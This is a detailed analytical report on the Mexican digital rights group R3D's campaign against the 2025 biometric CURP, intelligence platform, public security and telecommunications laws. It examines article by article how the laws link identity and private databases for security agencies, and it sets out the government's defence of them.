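# R3D's opposition to Mexico's biometric CURP and 2025 surveillance and telecommunications laws

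## The 2025 laws and R3D's campaign in Congress

On 16 July 2025 the Mexican government published a group of laws that add biometric data to the national population code, tie mobile phone lines to identified users and give security agencies access to linked databases. Red en Defensa de los Derechos Digitales (R3D), a Mexican digital rights non-profit, opposed the laws in Congress and later challenged them in court. R3D argues that together they create mass surveillance without adequate controls. The government says they will help find missing people and investigate crime.

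The CURP (Clave Única de Registro de Población) is a code of letters and digits that Mexico assigns to each citizen and legal resident. The biometric CURP is an identity document that combines this code with fingerprints and a photograph.

### The laws of 16 July 2025

Seven laws carry most of what R3D objects to. Pietrasanta (2025), in *Desempaque normativo y principios para la protección de datos en México*, a guide that R3D published that December, goes through the package article by article. In outline:

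- The General Population Law creates the biometric CURP.
- The missing-persons law (the General Law on Forced Disappearance) creates the Unified Identity Platform, a system for consulting and validating the CURP.
- The intelligence law creates the Central Intelligence Platform, through which security agencies consult linked databases.
- The General Law of the National Public Security System creates a National Information System, a set of registries on matters such as arrests, court orders and stolen vehicles.
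- The telecommunications law replaces the law of 2014, sets up a new regulator and requires operators to link each mobile line to an identified holder.
- The National Guard Law consolidates the Guard, a federal security force, under the command of the army.
- The Organic Law of the Federal Public Administration, as amended, lets the defence ministry carry out intelligence work for national security.

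An eighth measure, a law to cut bureaucratic procedures, links the CURP to Llave MX, the government's digital login. Duran (2025), in *Congress Approves 25 Laws Ahead of Regular Session*, attributes the biometric CURP to that law, while Pietrasanta traces the document to articles 91 Bis and 91 Sexies of the population law.

### The end of INAI

By the time these laws passed, INAI, the federal transparency and data protection institute, no longer existed. A constitutional reform of 20 December 2024 had abolished it and six other autonomous bodies, including the Federal Telecommunications Institute. President Andrés Manuel López Obrador had proposed the reform in February 2024, arguing that public spending had to come down and questioning whether some of the bodies worked. It became law under his successor, Claudia Sheinbaum. Pietrasanta records another explanation that circulated at the time,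 that INAI had ordered the government to release files it wanted to withhold, including contracts for the Pegasus spyware.

Two new data protection laws completed the transfer of INAI's data protection powers to a ministry, the Secretaría Anticorrupción y Buen Gobierno. Sheinbaum sent the bills to the Senate on 20 February 2025, and the government published the laws on 20 March. The ministry now supervises private companies and the federal executive. The courts, Congress and the remaining autonomous bodies each answer to their own internal control office.

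On 21 March, R3D criticised the loss of independence in a post whose title spoke of setbacks and missed opportunities. Unlike the ministry, INAI was autonomous and decided cases as a collegiate body outside the president's chain of command. A person who believes that a federal ministry has misused her fingerprints must now complain to another federal ministry. Pietrasanta also objects that the law on privately held data drops the supervisor's duty to report each year to Congress, that neither law expressly lists biometric data as sensitive, and that the changeover froze pending court cases on data protection for 180 days.

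The government defends the change largely on cost. In its first annual report, it said the new arrangement costs 52% less than INAI did, a saving of more than 500 million pesos a year. Pietrasanta notes that the government did not explain how it calculated the percentage. Even if the figure is right, it does not address R3D's objection that the new supervisor answers to the president.

### From the security bills to the telecommunications bill

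The security bills reached Congress on 13 February 2025, and R3D was attacking them in public within two days. Its director told the journalist Pamela Cerdeira that the reform was in essence a law for the mass surveillance of the population, because it would bring together every database, biometric data included. He called it the consolidation of a police state. The Chamber of Deputies' press office circulated a summary of the interview, Cerdeira (2025), in *Reforma de seguridad, vigilancia masiva de la población*, on 15 February, so the warning was at least within legislators' reach four months before they voted. (Some later coverage has Sheinbaum unveiling the security package on 9 June. The February interview rules that out as the date of the original bills.)

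In March the government added its proposals on missing persons, and the biometric CURP came with them.

R3D also drafted a model bill on surveillance controls, *Decreto por el que se reforman, derogan y adicionan diversas disposiciones*, based on its January 2025 report *El Estado de la Vigilancia*. The bill is written as an initiative from members of the Chamber of Deputies, with their names left blank. Its explanatory section calls for a federal judge to review every surveillance measure, either beforehand or immediately afterwards. The 2025 package took the opposite approach on several points. The draft shows that R3D had prepared a proposal, but without named sponsors it is weaker evidence that R3D had influence in Congress.

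The telecommunications bill followed in April. Congress had to pass a law, since the December reform had abolished the old regulator and ordered new legislation, but it could decide what the law said. According to a policy brief by the digital rights group Access Now and the free-expression organisation Article 19 (Access Now, 2025), another reason for haste was that Mexican television had been airing United States government advertisements against illegal immigration, which Sheinbaum called discriminatory.

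Accounts of the bill's timing differ. R3D's December guide places the controversy over the first draft in May 2025, while press reports have the Senate withdrawing the bill on 28 April. Congressional records show that the draft dates from April, although May does fit the public argument that followed. The covering letter in the Secretaría de Gobernación's *Se remite Iniciativa en Materia de Telecomunicaciones y Radiodifusión* (2025) is dated 22 April and was stamped by the Senate on 23 April. According to the Senado de la República's *Dictamen de las Comisiones Unidas de Radio, Televisión y Cinematografía* (2025), the committees' report on the bill, three committees took up the bill on 24 April and it had its first reading in the full chamber the same day. On 28 April Adán Augusto López Hernández, who chaired the Senate's political coordination board, asked the chamber to send the bill back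 to committee for redrafting, and the chamber agreed.

*Reconfiguración del Sector de Telecomunicaciones*, a note by lawyers at the firm Pérez-Llorca (Mancera de Arrigunaga, Fuentes Cataño et al., 2025), attributes the return to committee to possible problems with censorship and personal data. Only the concern about censorship led to a clear retreat.

### Article 109

Worries about censorship centred on article 109 of the bill. According to the text quoted in the business newspaper El Cronista, "competent authorities" could ask the new Digital Transformation and Telecommunications Agency to help temporarily block a digital platform that had breached obligations in "applicable rules". The agency is part of the federal executive.

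R3D responded with a legal brief on the committee text, *Análisis técnico y propuestas respecto del Dictamen de Ley Federal de Telecomunicaciones*. In it, R3D argues that blocking a whole platform is prior censorship, which article 7 of the constitution and article 13 of the American Convention on Human Rights forbid. The state may punish unlawful expression after the fact, but it may not keep a message from reaching the public. R3D compares blocking a platform to closing a television station. Mexico's Supreme Court has allowed the blocking of web pages only in exceptional cases, and R3D would confine the exception to content such as child sexual abuse material. Article 109 contained no such limit and did not require a court order. It left the grounds for blocking to unnamed rules, which an agency could write for itself.

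R3D's paraphrase is somewhat harsher than the wording in El Cronista because it omits the word "temporary" and the need for another authority to request the block. R3D's objection still applies, since even a temporary block would be imposed on unspecified grounds, without a judge, and before any finding of illegality.

In the brief, R3D recommended deleting the article and regulating platforms through a separate, longer process on digital services and markets, with rules on competition, interoperability and data protection aimed mainly at dominant companies. If senators insisted on regulating platforms in this bill, R3D proposed limiting the rules to transparency and accountability duties for dominant companies.

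Within days of sending the bill, Sheinbaum said at her morning press conference that Article 109 should be reworded or dropped, and that censorship had never been the aim. The government had removed the article by mid-May. José Antonio Peña Merino, the head of the digital agency, told reporters that it had caused "a certain misunderstanding" and was being removed to leave no room for doubt. *Mexico Removes Controversial Article From Telecom Law* (Duran, 2025) reported the deletion on 16 May.

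R3D can fairly claim only part of the credit for this. El Cronista reported mass rejection before the Senate pulled the bill, and Access Now and Article 19 were also pressing for changes. Sheinbaum had conceded the point before the Senate's consultation began.

### What the forums changed

That consultation consisted of five forums between 8 and 22 May, on telecommunications policy, coverage and spectrum, digital services, public broadcasting, and the rights of users and audiences. In the transcript in the Senado de la República's *Conversatorio de análisis Telecomunicaciones* (2025), the moderator, Senator Javier Corral, explains that the first session grew from six planned speakers to 25 after 74 people registered. The committees counted 89 speakers over the whole series, but their summary does not name them, so it does not show whether R3D spoke.

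The senators made one large institutional change in response. The original bill would have given the old regulator's powers to the digital agency. The new text, which the committees took up on 27 June, created the Comisión Reguladora de Telecomunicaciones (CRT), with five commissioners and what the committees called technical, operational and management independence. The committees said speakers had warned against concentrating power in bodies run by one person. The CRT is still part of the agency, however, so the change only partly makes up for the loss of an autonomous regulator.

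None of the five sessions was titled for surveillance, and R3D got very little on that subject. R3D's companion *Análisis técnico y propuestas*, on user data, showed that the committee text copied the 2014 provisions on metadata and real-time location almost word for word. Operators had to keep every user's metadata, the records of who contacted whom, when and from where, for 24 months. R3D proposed that authorities instead order operators to preserve data on particular lines relevant to an investigation. It accepted a two-year transition, reasoning that prosecutors could not yet act fast enough under such a system. The final law still required operators to retain metadata on all users.

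### The extraordinary session

Congress dealt with the package in an extraordinary session from 23 June to 2 July. The Chamber of Deputies passed the National Guard law on Tuesday 24 June. Courthouse News, in *Mexico approves security reforms allowing military to collect personal data* (2025), reported 445 votes for the public security law on Wednesday evening and 368 for the intelligence law early on Thursday. The intelligence law received 77 fewer votes, which suggests that some opposition deputies were willing to accept new police registries but not the intelligence platform. El Cronista reported that the Senate voted 77 to 33 for the telecommunications law.

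Press totals of the session's reforms vary because reporters counted different things. Courthouse News expected up to 22 reforms, and Duran later counted 14 reforms that modified 25 laws. A single decree can amend several laws, so neither number measures the size of the surveillance package.

During these days, R3D issued a joint statement with Article 19. The statement, as quoted by Courthouse News, warned that the bills, separately and together, created "a dangerous panorama for human rights". A different and better documented statement, Data Cívica's *Organizaciones rechazamos el paquete legislativo que avanza para legalizar la vigilancia* (2025), followed on 26 June. Its 13 signatories include Amnesty International, Article 19's regional office and the research centre Fundar, but not R3D. The text does cite *Ejército Espía*, the investigation into military spying that R3D hosts on its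 website.

The 13 signatories objected to the content of the bills and to Congress passing them without open hearings. They said the National Guard law let the Guard obtain retained phone data or track a device without a judge's authorisation. They also pointed out that the law allowed the Guard to run undercover operations, which the Supreme Court had struck down in 2023. They reported that the latest draft of the telecommunications bill had added "intelligence bodies" to those entitled to user data. If they read the draft correctly, the rewrite that removed article 109 also widened the surveillance provisions. The signatories asked the deputies to reject the remaining bills and the senators to discard any that reached them. Congress passed the package, and the Cámara de Diputados' *Ley en Materia de Telecomunicaciones y Radiodifusión* (2025) has the same gazette date as the other laws,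 16 July.

Criticism from outside Mexico came after the vote, when the Global Network Initiative's *Expanding State Surveillance* called on the government, Congress and the courts to reconsider the laws. The organisation, whose members include technology companies, investors, academics and civil society groups, warned that firms could face sanctions under poorly defined duties, a problem R3D's campaign had emphasised less. It asked for independent court orders before any access to user data, legal protection for companies that receive government demands, and a review that includes civil society and industry. It also doubted the independence of the CRT, since the executive now controls both telecommunications policy and its enforcement.

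On 2 September 2025, R3D announced amparo suits against the package. An amparo is a legal action by which a person challenges a law or official act that violates their rights. Pietrasanta explains that since the judicial reform of September 2024, amparos against laws can no longer have general effects, so a favourable ruling protects only those who brought the case.

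## R3D's case against compulsory biometric identity and linked databases

R3D makes the argument behind its amparo suits most fully in Pietrasanta's December 2025 guide. The guide does not number its steps, but they come to this:

1. Every public office and private business will demand one identity document, the biometric CURP.
2. Each use of the document leaves a record.
3. The Unified Identity Platform gathers those records.
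4. The Central Intelligence Platform lets police, intelligence and military bodies search them, along with other public and private databases.
5. Secrecy and weak oversight hide misuse.
6. The result is mass surveillance.

The statutes strongly support the claims about searching and secrecy, but they provide much less support for the claim that businesses must log what people do.

### One document for every service

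Article 91 Bis of the *Ley General de Población* (population law), as published by the Cámara de Diputados, makes the CURP with fingerprints and a photograph the compulsory national identity document, which everyone in the country must accept. It also requires the Secretaría de Gobernación, the interior ministry, to get a person's consent before adding biometric data to the code. Article 91 Sexies requires every public body and private party to ask for the CURP when providing a service. That article does not use the word "biometric", and the older CURP, an 18-character code, still exists under article 91.

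Pietrasanta reads the two articles together and concludes that people will need the biometric document for every service. The law firm CCN (2025) read them the same way, and also reported officials' assurances that the change would be gradual. This reading is natural, since a compulsory identity document would serve little purpose if nobody had to show it. Still, a clinic that asks only for the CURP's 18 characters could argue that it has obeyed article 91 Sexies.

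The penalty is narrower than Pietrasanta suggests. Article 114 Bis sets fines of roughly 1.1 to 2.3 million pesos at the 2025 rate (10,000 to 20,000 times the UMA, a daily unit Mexico uses to calculate fines). It applies to authorities and private parties that repeatedly breach article 91 Bis after a warning, and it does not mention article 91 Sexies. A bank therefore risks a fine if it keeps refusing to accept the biometric document, but apparently not under this article for failing to ask for a CURP.

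### Must businesses log transactions?

According to Pietrasanta, the law will require every company that sells goods or services to build systems that record all transactions, keep the data and share it with authorities in whatever format they require. No article in the population law or the intelligence law contains that duty in those terms. Article 91 Sexies of the population law only requires businesses to request the CURP. Article 24 of the intelligence law (Cámara de Diputados, *Ley del Sistema Nacional de Investigación e Inteligencia*, 2025) covers people and companies that already have databases. Article 25 is closer to the duty Pietrasanta describes, but it requires only public institutions to digitise and organise information.

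Much of R3D's argument holds even without a duty to log CURP use. A clinic that has to ask for a patient's CURP will usually write it down, and banks, hospitals and phone companies keep customer records anyway. A cash purchase at a market stall probably leaves no record, so the claim that the state will see all of a person's daily activities fails there unless later rules require one.

Those rules matter most for identity checks. When a business verifies a CURP against the government's platform, the query could leave a record of who asked about whom, and when. The statutes do not settle whether the ministry keeps such a record. Article 91 Sexies leaves the details to regulations, so the answer depends on the platform's operating guidelines and the technical manuals that accompany them. The ministry published the guidelines on 27 November 2025, according to IBERO's *Lineamientos Plataforma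 Única de Identidad* (2025), a legal notice from the private Universidad Iberoamericana.

### What the Unified Identity Platform gathers

Under article 91 Quater of the population law, the Unified Identity Platform serves to consult, validate and manage CURPs. Pietrasanta claims, based on article 12 of the missing-persons law, that the platform will also collect all the information generated by the use of the biometric document. Since daily life will require the document, Pietrasanta argues, the platform will record all daily activity.

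IBERO's *CURP Biométrica y Plataforma Única de Identidad* (2025), a summary of the July decree, describes a system with a more specific purpose, which is to trace people reported missing. The platform will contain personal and biometric data that authorities collect, and it will continuously search other registers for any new movement or entry under a missing person's CURP. These include the national register of missing people, criminal investigation files and the forensic data bank, as well as the private registers of banks, transport firms, clinics, phone companies, schools, couriers, religious bodies and addiction centres. Prosecutors and search commissions have access, and businesses that withhold their data face fines on the same scale as those in article 114 Bis.

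According to IBERO, the decree provides for a tool to search many registers, which is different from a store of everyone's transactions. R3D still has reason to worry, because a system that can spot a missing person's CURP at a bank or a courier could technically spot anyone's, and only the legal limit on its purpose prevents that.

This part of the package does require private databases in the listed sectors to connect, along with any other private register that authorities need to consult to find a missing person. The duty already applies to schools and universities. IBERO told its community that the platform's rules oblige private education providers to connect any register or database, and that the technical manual applied to the university.

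### What the Central Intelligence Platform can search

R3D's case is strongest against article 28 of the intelligence law. The article gives the Centro Nacional de Inteligencia (CNI), the intelligence agency inside the federal security ministry, direct and unrestricted access to the Unified Identity Platform. This covers everything the interior ministry integrates, stores, generates, collects or processes through the platform. The access must be for public security intelligence, but the article does not require a suspect, an open case or a judge's order.

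The CNI runs the Central Intelligence Platform. Pietrasanta calls it a centralised database, while article 36 describes a tool for consulting databases that other bodies hold. These descriptions differ less than they seem to, because article 31 requires bodies to send their information to the CNI when a live link is impossible, and article 43 refers to information that the platform hosts.

Article 39 sorts the bodies that connect to the platform into groups:

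- Security ministries, prosecutors, state police, prisons and command centres must connect their intelligence systems permanently.
- The CNI may connect other public bodies by official letter, among them the tax service, the Financial Intelligence Unit and the banking regulator.
- The CNI may connect companies, private individuals and foreign governments or firms, by direct request or by agreement.

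Pietrasanta's claim that the platform will interconnect all public and private databases is close to the law's text for public data but overstates it for private data. Articles 30 and 38 provide for real-time connection to public databases and oblige public bodies to allow it. Under article 30, the CNI consults private sources through an agreement or an official request. A company does not have to keep a permanent link open merely because it has a database, but article 24 obliges it to cooperate.

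A request could cover almost anything. Article 24's list includes number plates, biometrics, tax, banking, health and telecommunications records, and any other source that could yield useful information. Article 27 lets the CNI decide which public and private systems would contribute. Article 39 allows permanent private links, which conflicts with article 12's requirement that they have a set time and purpose.

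Article 32 allows automated programs and artificial intelligence to organise and link the data, so an analyst could look for patterns across many people as well as search for one person. Pietrasanta asks for specific safeguards where algorithms are used in decisions that affect people.

The armed forces hold three of the 13 seats on the council that directs the system, through the heads of the defence ministry, the navy and the National Guard. Article 44 also gives the Guard direct access to databases and records produced by the platform's operation, for investigations under a prosecutor's command. The Guard is under army command, so R3D is right to call this military access.

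It is less clear whether army officers outside the Guard can run searches. The defence ministry's duty to connect its systems through the Guard gives the CNI access to military files, but does not by itself give the army access to the platform. However, the defence ministry and the navy sit on the CNI's working group for serious crime, and article 40 lets the CNI share information with connected bodies. Pietrasanta also cites the defence ministry's new power to conduct national security intelligence, and infers that the army could request data for itself.

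### Secrecy and oversight

Article 1 makes the system's information, plans, methods and decisions reserved and confidential. Under article 51, people with access must sign a promise of secrecy that outlasts their job. Anyone who learns of intelligence products, sources or operations, for whatever reason, must not spread them. Article 51 has no exception for a journalist or an official who exposes abuse. Pietrasanta cites articles 1 and 51 to claim that the state can punish those who share such information. But the clause on penalties is in article 10, which protects the council's deliberations and agreements and relies on penalties in other laws.

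The law contains safeguards. Article 42 requires different access levels for different users, and article 39 requires the CNI to destroy any information it does not use in specific investigations. But the CNI itself sets the access levels and carries out the destruction, with no deadline or outside inspector.

Several articles also require compliance with the data protection laws, but these add less protection than they seem to. As Pietrasanta shows, a public body may pass data to another without consent for a purpose compatible with or analogous to the original one. A company may share data without consent when a law provides for it, as the intelligence law does, or when the justice system needs the data.

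Article 8 supports R3D's point about oversight more strongly than the guide does, because it makes the head of the Secretaría Anticorrupción y Buen Gobierno, the ministry that took over from INAI, a voting member of the intelligence council. A person who complained to the ministry about the platform would be complaining to one of the bodies that direct it.

### From a clinic visit to an intelligence search

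Suppose a woman enrols for the biometric CURP and shows it at a private clinic. Months later, an intelligence analyst searches for her.

| Event | Data created or used | Who holds it | Legal basis | Judicial check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She enrols | Fingerprints and photograph, joined to her CURP | Interior ministry's population registry | Population law, article 91 Bis | None; she must consent |
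| The clinic asks for her CURP | CURP in her patient record | Clinic | Population law, article 91 Sexies | None |
| The clinic verifies the CURP | Possibly a record of the check | Interior ministry, if it keeps one | Population law, article 91 Quater, and the platform's guidelines | None in the statute |
| The clinic connects its register for missing-person searches | Patient entries that a search can reach | Clinic, with access for prosecutors and search commissions | Missing-persons law | None in IBERO's summary |
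| The analyst searches her CURP | Identity data and perhaps linked entries | Interior ministry; the CNI holds the result | Intelligence law, articles 28 and 36 | None |
| The analyst asks the clinic for her file | Copy of the medical record | Clinic, then the CNI | Intelligence law, articles 24, 26, 30 and 39 | Only where other rules require it |
| A National Guard investigator uses the result | Investigation file | Guard and prosecutor | Intelligence law, article 44 | A prosecutor directs the work; the article does not require a judge |

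If the clinic's entries count as information that the interior ministry "integrates" or "processes" through the identity platform, article 28 gives the analyst immediate access to them without a request to the clinic or a judge. Otherwise, the analyst must send the clinic a request. Article 28 is broad enough to be read as covering the entries, and nothing in the intelligence law excludes private registers linked to the identity platform.

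A clinic might not realise this when it connects. The *Manual Técnico de la solución tecnológica para instituciones diversas*, the technical manual for institutions that join the identity platform, lists legal bases including the missing-persons law, the population law and the data protection law for companies. The list does not include the intelligence law, though it is expressly not exhaustive.

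If the woman had gone to a bank, the analyst could also have searched any records about her held by the banking regulator or the Financial Intelligence Unit. The CNI can connect to either agency by official letter, without approaching the bank.

Whether this is mass surveillance depends on the definition. Article 28 is enough to meet the definition if the term means that agencies can search data about anyone without first suspecting that person, though only for data the identity platform holds. Without a logging rule, the statutes do not establish mass surveillance in the sense of the state recording everyone's activities. Pietrasanta describes something broader, in which officials can learn where people are, whom they meet and everything they do each day. That would require the logging rule or extensive links to private databases.

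### Function creep, breach and pressure on critics

Function creep is the use of data for a purpose other than the one for which it was collected. The intelligence law makes this lawful, since article 28 gives the CNI access to a platform that Congress created to find missing people. Article 40 also allows the CNI to pass information from its own platform to other public bodies for statistics, planning and policy. A clinic's data can therefore lawfully reach public bodies that have nothing to do with the clinic.

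A breach is a separate danger because it can happen even if nobody with lawful access abuses the data. A person whose fingerprints are stolen cannot change them as she would a password. Article 91 Bis puts the biometric data in the interior ministry's population registry, so this central store is at risk whether the identity platform keeps its own copy or reads from the registry. The intelligence law requires encryption and secure networks, but article 43 also allows backups on removable devices and in paper files. In September 2022 President López Obrador confirmed that hackers had broken into the defence ministry's systems. The group, Guacamaya, had taken about six terabytes of material. That theft did not involve the CURP, but it shows that data held by a security ministry is not necessarily safe.

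Drawing on R3D's January 2025 surveillance report, Pietrasanta writes that authorities used phone metadata and location data to harass, watch and stalk human rights defenders, journalists and political opponents. Prosecutors avoided court orders by asking companies directly or by using an emergency procedure, and some of the authorities that made requests had no legal power to do so. This misuse suggests that officials will evade a weak check, and article 28 contains no check at all. However, the misuse involved phone records and predates both platforms, so it is not evidence that anyone has misused the new system.

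The law also leaves some room for political use. Article 32 lists social, economic and political studies among the system's products, provided they help identify threats to public security. Article 34 includes independence from political considerations among the standards for training analysts, but no outside body enforces it. Pietrasanta argues that the laws give officials tools to pressure people, and that they create a hostile environment that inhibits political criticism and dissent. This is plausible, but the guide does not measure the effect.

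### CAJAR v. Colombia

R3D takes its legal standard for intelligence files from an Inter-American Court of Human Rights judgment of 18 October 2023. The case concerned the Corporación Colectivo de Abogados José Alvear Restrepo (CAJAR), a group of Colombian human rights lawyers. According to Pietrasanta, Colombia's armed forces, police and intelligence department, the DAS, compiled records on the lawyers and their families during the 1990s. Agents followed them, intercepted their calls, emails, faxes and letters, and photographed their homes and offices. Agents also demanded their personal data from private organisations, which is the practice closest to the Mexican scheme.

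Colombia described these activities as intelligence work. The court found that the state had used the information to persecute the lawyers systematically, for political ends that were illegitimate in a democratic society. It also held that acting without judicial control was incompatible with the American Convention on Human Rights. Colombia had to change its intelligence laws and manuals, train its agencies and give people a way to control the data the state holds about them.

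The court requires laws on intelligence files to state the reasons that justify keeping personal data, and those reasons must limit what agencies do. Mexico's law gives the prevention, investigation and prosecution of crime as its reasons, which limit agencies very little. Article 35 gives priority to serious offences such as murder, kidnapping and disappearance, but its list is open-ended and other crimes still qualify.

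The law must also define the kinds of data that agencies may keep. Article 24 fails this requirement more clearly, because its long list ends with a catch-all for any source that could yield useful information.

Finally, the law must set rules for using, keeping, checking, correcting, deleting and disclosing the data. Mexican law has a rule on destruction but sets no deadline, and it leaves most of the other rules to the CNI, the intelligence council or general data protection law.

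The court also recognised the lawyers' right to see their intelligence files and have the data corrected or deleted. Mexicans can ask public bodies for their own data, but the data protection law for those bodies has 12 grounds for refusal. One covers data whose everyday use is necessary and proportionate to maintain the stability of the Mexican state. This ground, combined with the secrecy in the intelligence law, gives the CNI an easy basis for refusing requests.

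On judicial control, article 26 of the intelligence law mentions prior review of private data "where applicable", and article 28 does not mention it. The judgment was against Colombia and does not strike down any Mexican law. The facts of that case were also much worse than anything yet documented about the Mexican platforms. But the judgment's requirements concern what a law must contain, so R3D can rely on them without showing comparable abuse in Mexico.

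### The proportionality test

The Inter-American Court and Mexico's Supreme Court both apply a proportionality test to limits on privacy. A limit must pursue a legitimate aim, actually serve that aim, and be the least intrusive means available. Its benefit must also outweigh the harm to privacy.

R3D's better argument is that less intrusive means exist. When the Supreme Court struck down PANAUT, a register of mobile phone users, in 2022, it named alternatives such as access controls, judicial authorisation, time limits on storage, less sensitive data and no general register. R3D would have trouble disputing the laws' aims, because finding missing people and investigating crime are legitimate goals, and searching many registers for a missing person's CURP could plausibly help.

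Article 28 looks especially weak on this point. R3D wants the law to require judicial authorisation for access to data in both platforms, strict limits on how long authorities keep data, and a ban on compulsory links to tax, health and financial databases unless there are controls. Its model bill allows a judge to review urgent measures immediately afterwards, which answers the likely objection that police chasing a kidnapper cannot wait for a judge. A check on the CNI would not have to slow the search for missing people either, because prosecutors and search commissions have access to the identity platform that does not depend on article 28.

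## The government's case, and the disputes over compulsion and missing people

Sheinbaum's government proposed the biometric CURP in March 2025, after search collectives (relatives who look for missing people themselves) found a ranch in Teuchitlán, Jalisco, where captors had held victims of forced recruitment. *Mexico’s government is using the disappeared to build a surveillance state* (Wattenbarger, 2025) traces the proposal to the attention that followed the discovery and to a United Nations committee's finding of systematic disappearances by the state.

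### The case for one identity system

On 24 March Ernestina Godoy, the president's legal counsel, presented the Unified Identity Platform as part of a plan to issue alerts about missing people, search for them and locate them. According to Xinhua's *Gobierno de México crea plataforma de identificación y base de desaparecidos* (2025), she said the platform would be each person's main identification from birth. Officials would be able to consult a CURP with a photograph and fingerprints in real time. Authorities, institutions and private parties would exchange information through the system, which would also help update the national forensic data bank. State prosecutors would gain stronger powers to search and investigate.

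The gap Godoy described is real. The older CURP has no fingerprints attached to it, and Mexico's main identity card is the voter card, which the autonomous electoral institute (INE) issues only to adults. If a hospital admitted an unconscious man whose family had reported him missing in another state, a prosecutor with access to a shared registry could match his fingerprints without first guessing which institution might have his records.

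The government also expects the document to reduce identity theft and speed up paperwork. According to El Cronista, Sheinbaum said it would let patients receive care at any hospital of the two main public insurers, IMSS and ISSSTE, which would handle the administration between themselves. On privacy, she said that banks already ask customers for biometric data, "even your face", according to Mexico News Daily's *What is Mexico’s new biometric CURP and is it obligatory?* She promised that the government's systems were secure and that nobody would misuse the data. The comparison with banks is only partly apt, because banks do not collect fingerprints for a registry that the intelligence agency can search.

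Sheinbaum also denied that the government would take over the electoral roll. El Cronista reported her saying that the government had not asked for the roll and that the law did not provide for its transfer, but would only speed up an existing procedure in which investigators ask INE for data on particular people linked to a case. But INE's own study, which came to light on 31 July 2025, warned that the law obliged the institute to give the federal government information without rules or limits, putting the data of more than 100 million citizens at risk, according to Vocero. INE had also asked the digital agency what it needed to do to sign an agreement on identity checks, and had received no answer when Vocero reported.

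### The defence of the intelligence law

Sheinbaum defended the intelligence law at her press conference on 27 June 2025, the day after the deputies passed it. She said the law had nothing to do with tapping phones, which requires a court order. El Cronista quoted her as saying that its purpose was to investigate crimes, "not to know where each person is". She argued that bringing together more than 20 scattered databases would help investigators trace a car or a criminal network faster and take stronger cases to court.

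Her point about phone taps is fair, but it does not answer R3D's main objection, which is to searches of records without a judge's order. Her statement about people's whereabouts describes what the government intends to do with the system, but does not identify a rule that would stop an analyst from looking for someone.

Héctor Elizalde Mora of the federal prosecutor's office gives a fuller defence in *Reforma a la Ley del Sistema Nacional de Investigación e Inteligencia* (2026). He argues that federal, state and municipal agencies used to hold their information separately, which kept them from sharing it in time or planning together and made it harder to cooperate with other countries against cross-border crime. He writes that a security policy without intelligence operates blindly. He adds that the constitution already lets the federal security ministry and the National Guard investigate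 crimes under a prosecutor's direction, so the law coordinates bodies that have a legitimate role in investigations.

Elizalde Mora also says that private parties must hand over records only after a formal request or under an agreement, that data protection law applies, and that police intelligence work requires an order from a prosecutor or a judge. He bases this last requirement on the constitution and international standards. The intelligence law would meet much of R3D's objection if it required such an order for every search, but article 28, which gives the intelligence agency access to the identity platform, does not. He also relies on the data protection laws of 2010 and 2017, which Congress had already replaced.

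### Is the biometric CURP compulsory?

Sheinbaum says the law makes the biometric CURP voluntary. The consent rule in article 91 Bis of the population law supports her claim. Under the text published by the Cámara de Diputados, a person must also authorise any transfer of biometric data that another authority already holds. Yet the same article calls the resulting document "obligatory".

Another part of the law supports Sheinbaum's reading. Article 98, which dates from 1992, expressly obliges citizens to obtain a different card, the Cédula de Identidad Ciudadana, but Article 91 Bis places no comparable duty on individuals. "Obligatory" can therefore be read to mean that an office or business must accept the document if someone presents it.

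The fines in article 114 Bis fit this narrower reading. They apply to authorities at every level of government and to private parties (*particulares*), a term that can include individuals. But a person who declines to give her fingerprints is using the consent rule in article 91 Bis, so she apparently breaches no duty and faces no fine for not enrolling.

The pressure to enrol would instead come from losing access to services. A transitional article gave all public and private bodies 90 days to require the CURP for their procedures and services. Like article 91 Sexies, it refers to the CURP without specifying the biometric version. Officials' early assurances of a gradual change did little to clarify this. According to LexBlog (2025), they meant only that the document would not be mandatory immediately, not that it would remain voluntary.

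In April 2026, a federal appeals court in Toluca rejected the idea that the biometric CURP is voluntary in practice. It reasoned that public bodies, and in some cases private ones, would generally ask for it, so a person without it could be unable to obtain services. The judges voted two to one, according to Navarrete Lezama (2026) in *Revisará Suprema Corte la CURP biométrica*.

Practice has so far been looser than the court expected. Press reports in August 2025 predicted that the biometric version would become compulsory in February 2026 and that offices would stop accepting the older one. But in August 2026, Interior Minister Rosa Icela Rodríguez still described enrolment as "not precisely" obligatory. The telecommunications regulator, the CRT, also says that phone companies must not demand fingerprints, iris scans or the biometric CURP when they register a line, according to El Imparcial's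 *Registro de celulares en México* (2026).

Article 91 Ter links the biometric CURP to the national health system's register, and the government now promotes enrolment alongside a universal health card. Rodríguez presented the link as a way to speed up enrolment, not as a condition for treatment. But if clinics began to require the biometric CURP, patients who depend on public hospitals would have little choice but to enrol.

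### Enrolment and delays

The government began with pilot projects in Veracruz, Mexico City and the State of Mexico, and planned to open enrolment at civil registry and population registry offices on 16 October 2025. The legal deadlines for building the platform, setting up checks and connecting agencies to the population registry had all passed by November.

El Cronista (2026) reported that one civil registry office, at Pueblito Mexicano, stopped issuing the biometric CURP in early 2026 because the 2025 programme had ended and the operating rules for 2026 had not arrived. The office's director could not say when it would resume. The stoppage at this one office does not show that enrolment was suspended nationally.

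Rodríguez gave the clearest official account of progress on 21 August 2026. She said enrolment was slower than it should be, partly because it was not compulsory, and that she expected the health card to help. Bonilla (2026), in *Reportan lento registro en la CURP Biométrica*, quotes no enrolment total from her, so it is hard to judge how far behind the programme is.

Distrust may also be slowing enrolment. In an August 2025 poll of 500 adults by the newspaper El Financiero, reported by Mexico News Daily, 48% agreed with adding biometric data to the CURP and 49% disagreed. Some 49% had a lot of confidence or some confidence in the government's ability to store the data safely, and 49% had little or none.

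Accounts also differ on what data people are enrolling. Article 91 Bis names fingerprints and a photograph, while Mexico News Daily lists iris scans and a digital signature as well. Sheinbaum has mentioned iris scans too, but as data people would give voluntarily.

### How the platform would search for a missing person

IBERO's summary of the July decree and Godoy's presentation suggest a search along these lines:

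1. A family reports someone missing, and the authorities link the report to that person's CURP.
2. The platform watches connected registers for new activity under the CURP, such as a clinic visit or a bank transaction.
3. Prosecutors or a search commission see the activity and follow it up.
4. If forensic staff find an unidentified body, they can compare its fingerprints with those in the registry.

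Monitoring a missing person's CURP for activity requires only the 18-character code. Fingerprints become useful when someone, alive or dead, is found without a name. R3D can therefore accept that a missing-person alert is useful and still dispute the need to collect everyone's biometrics.

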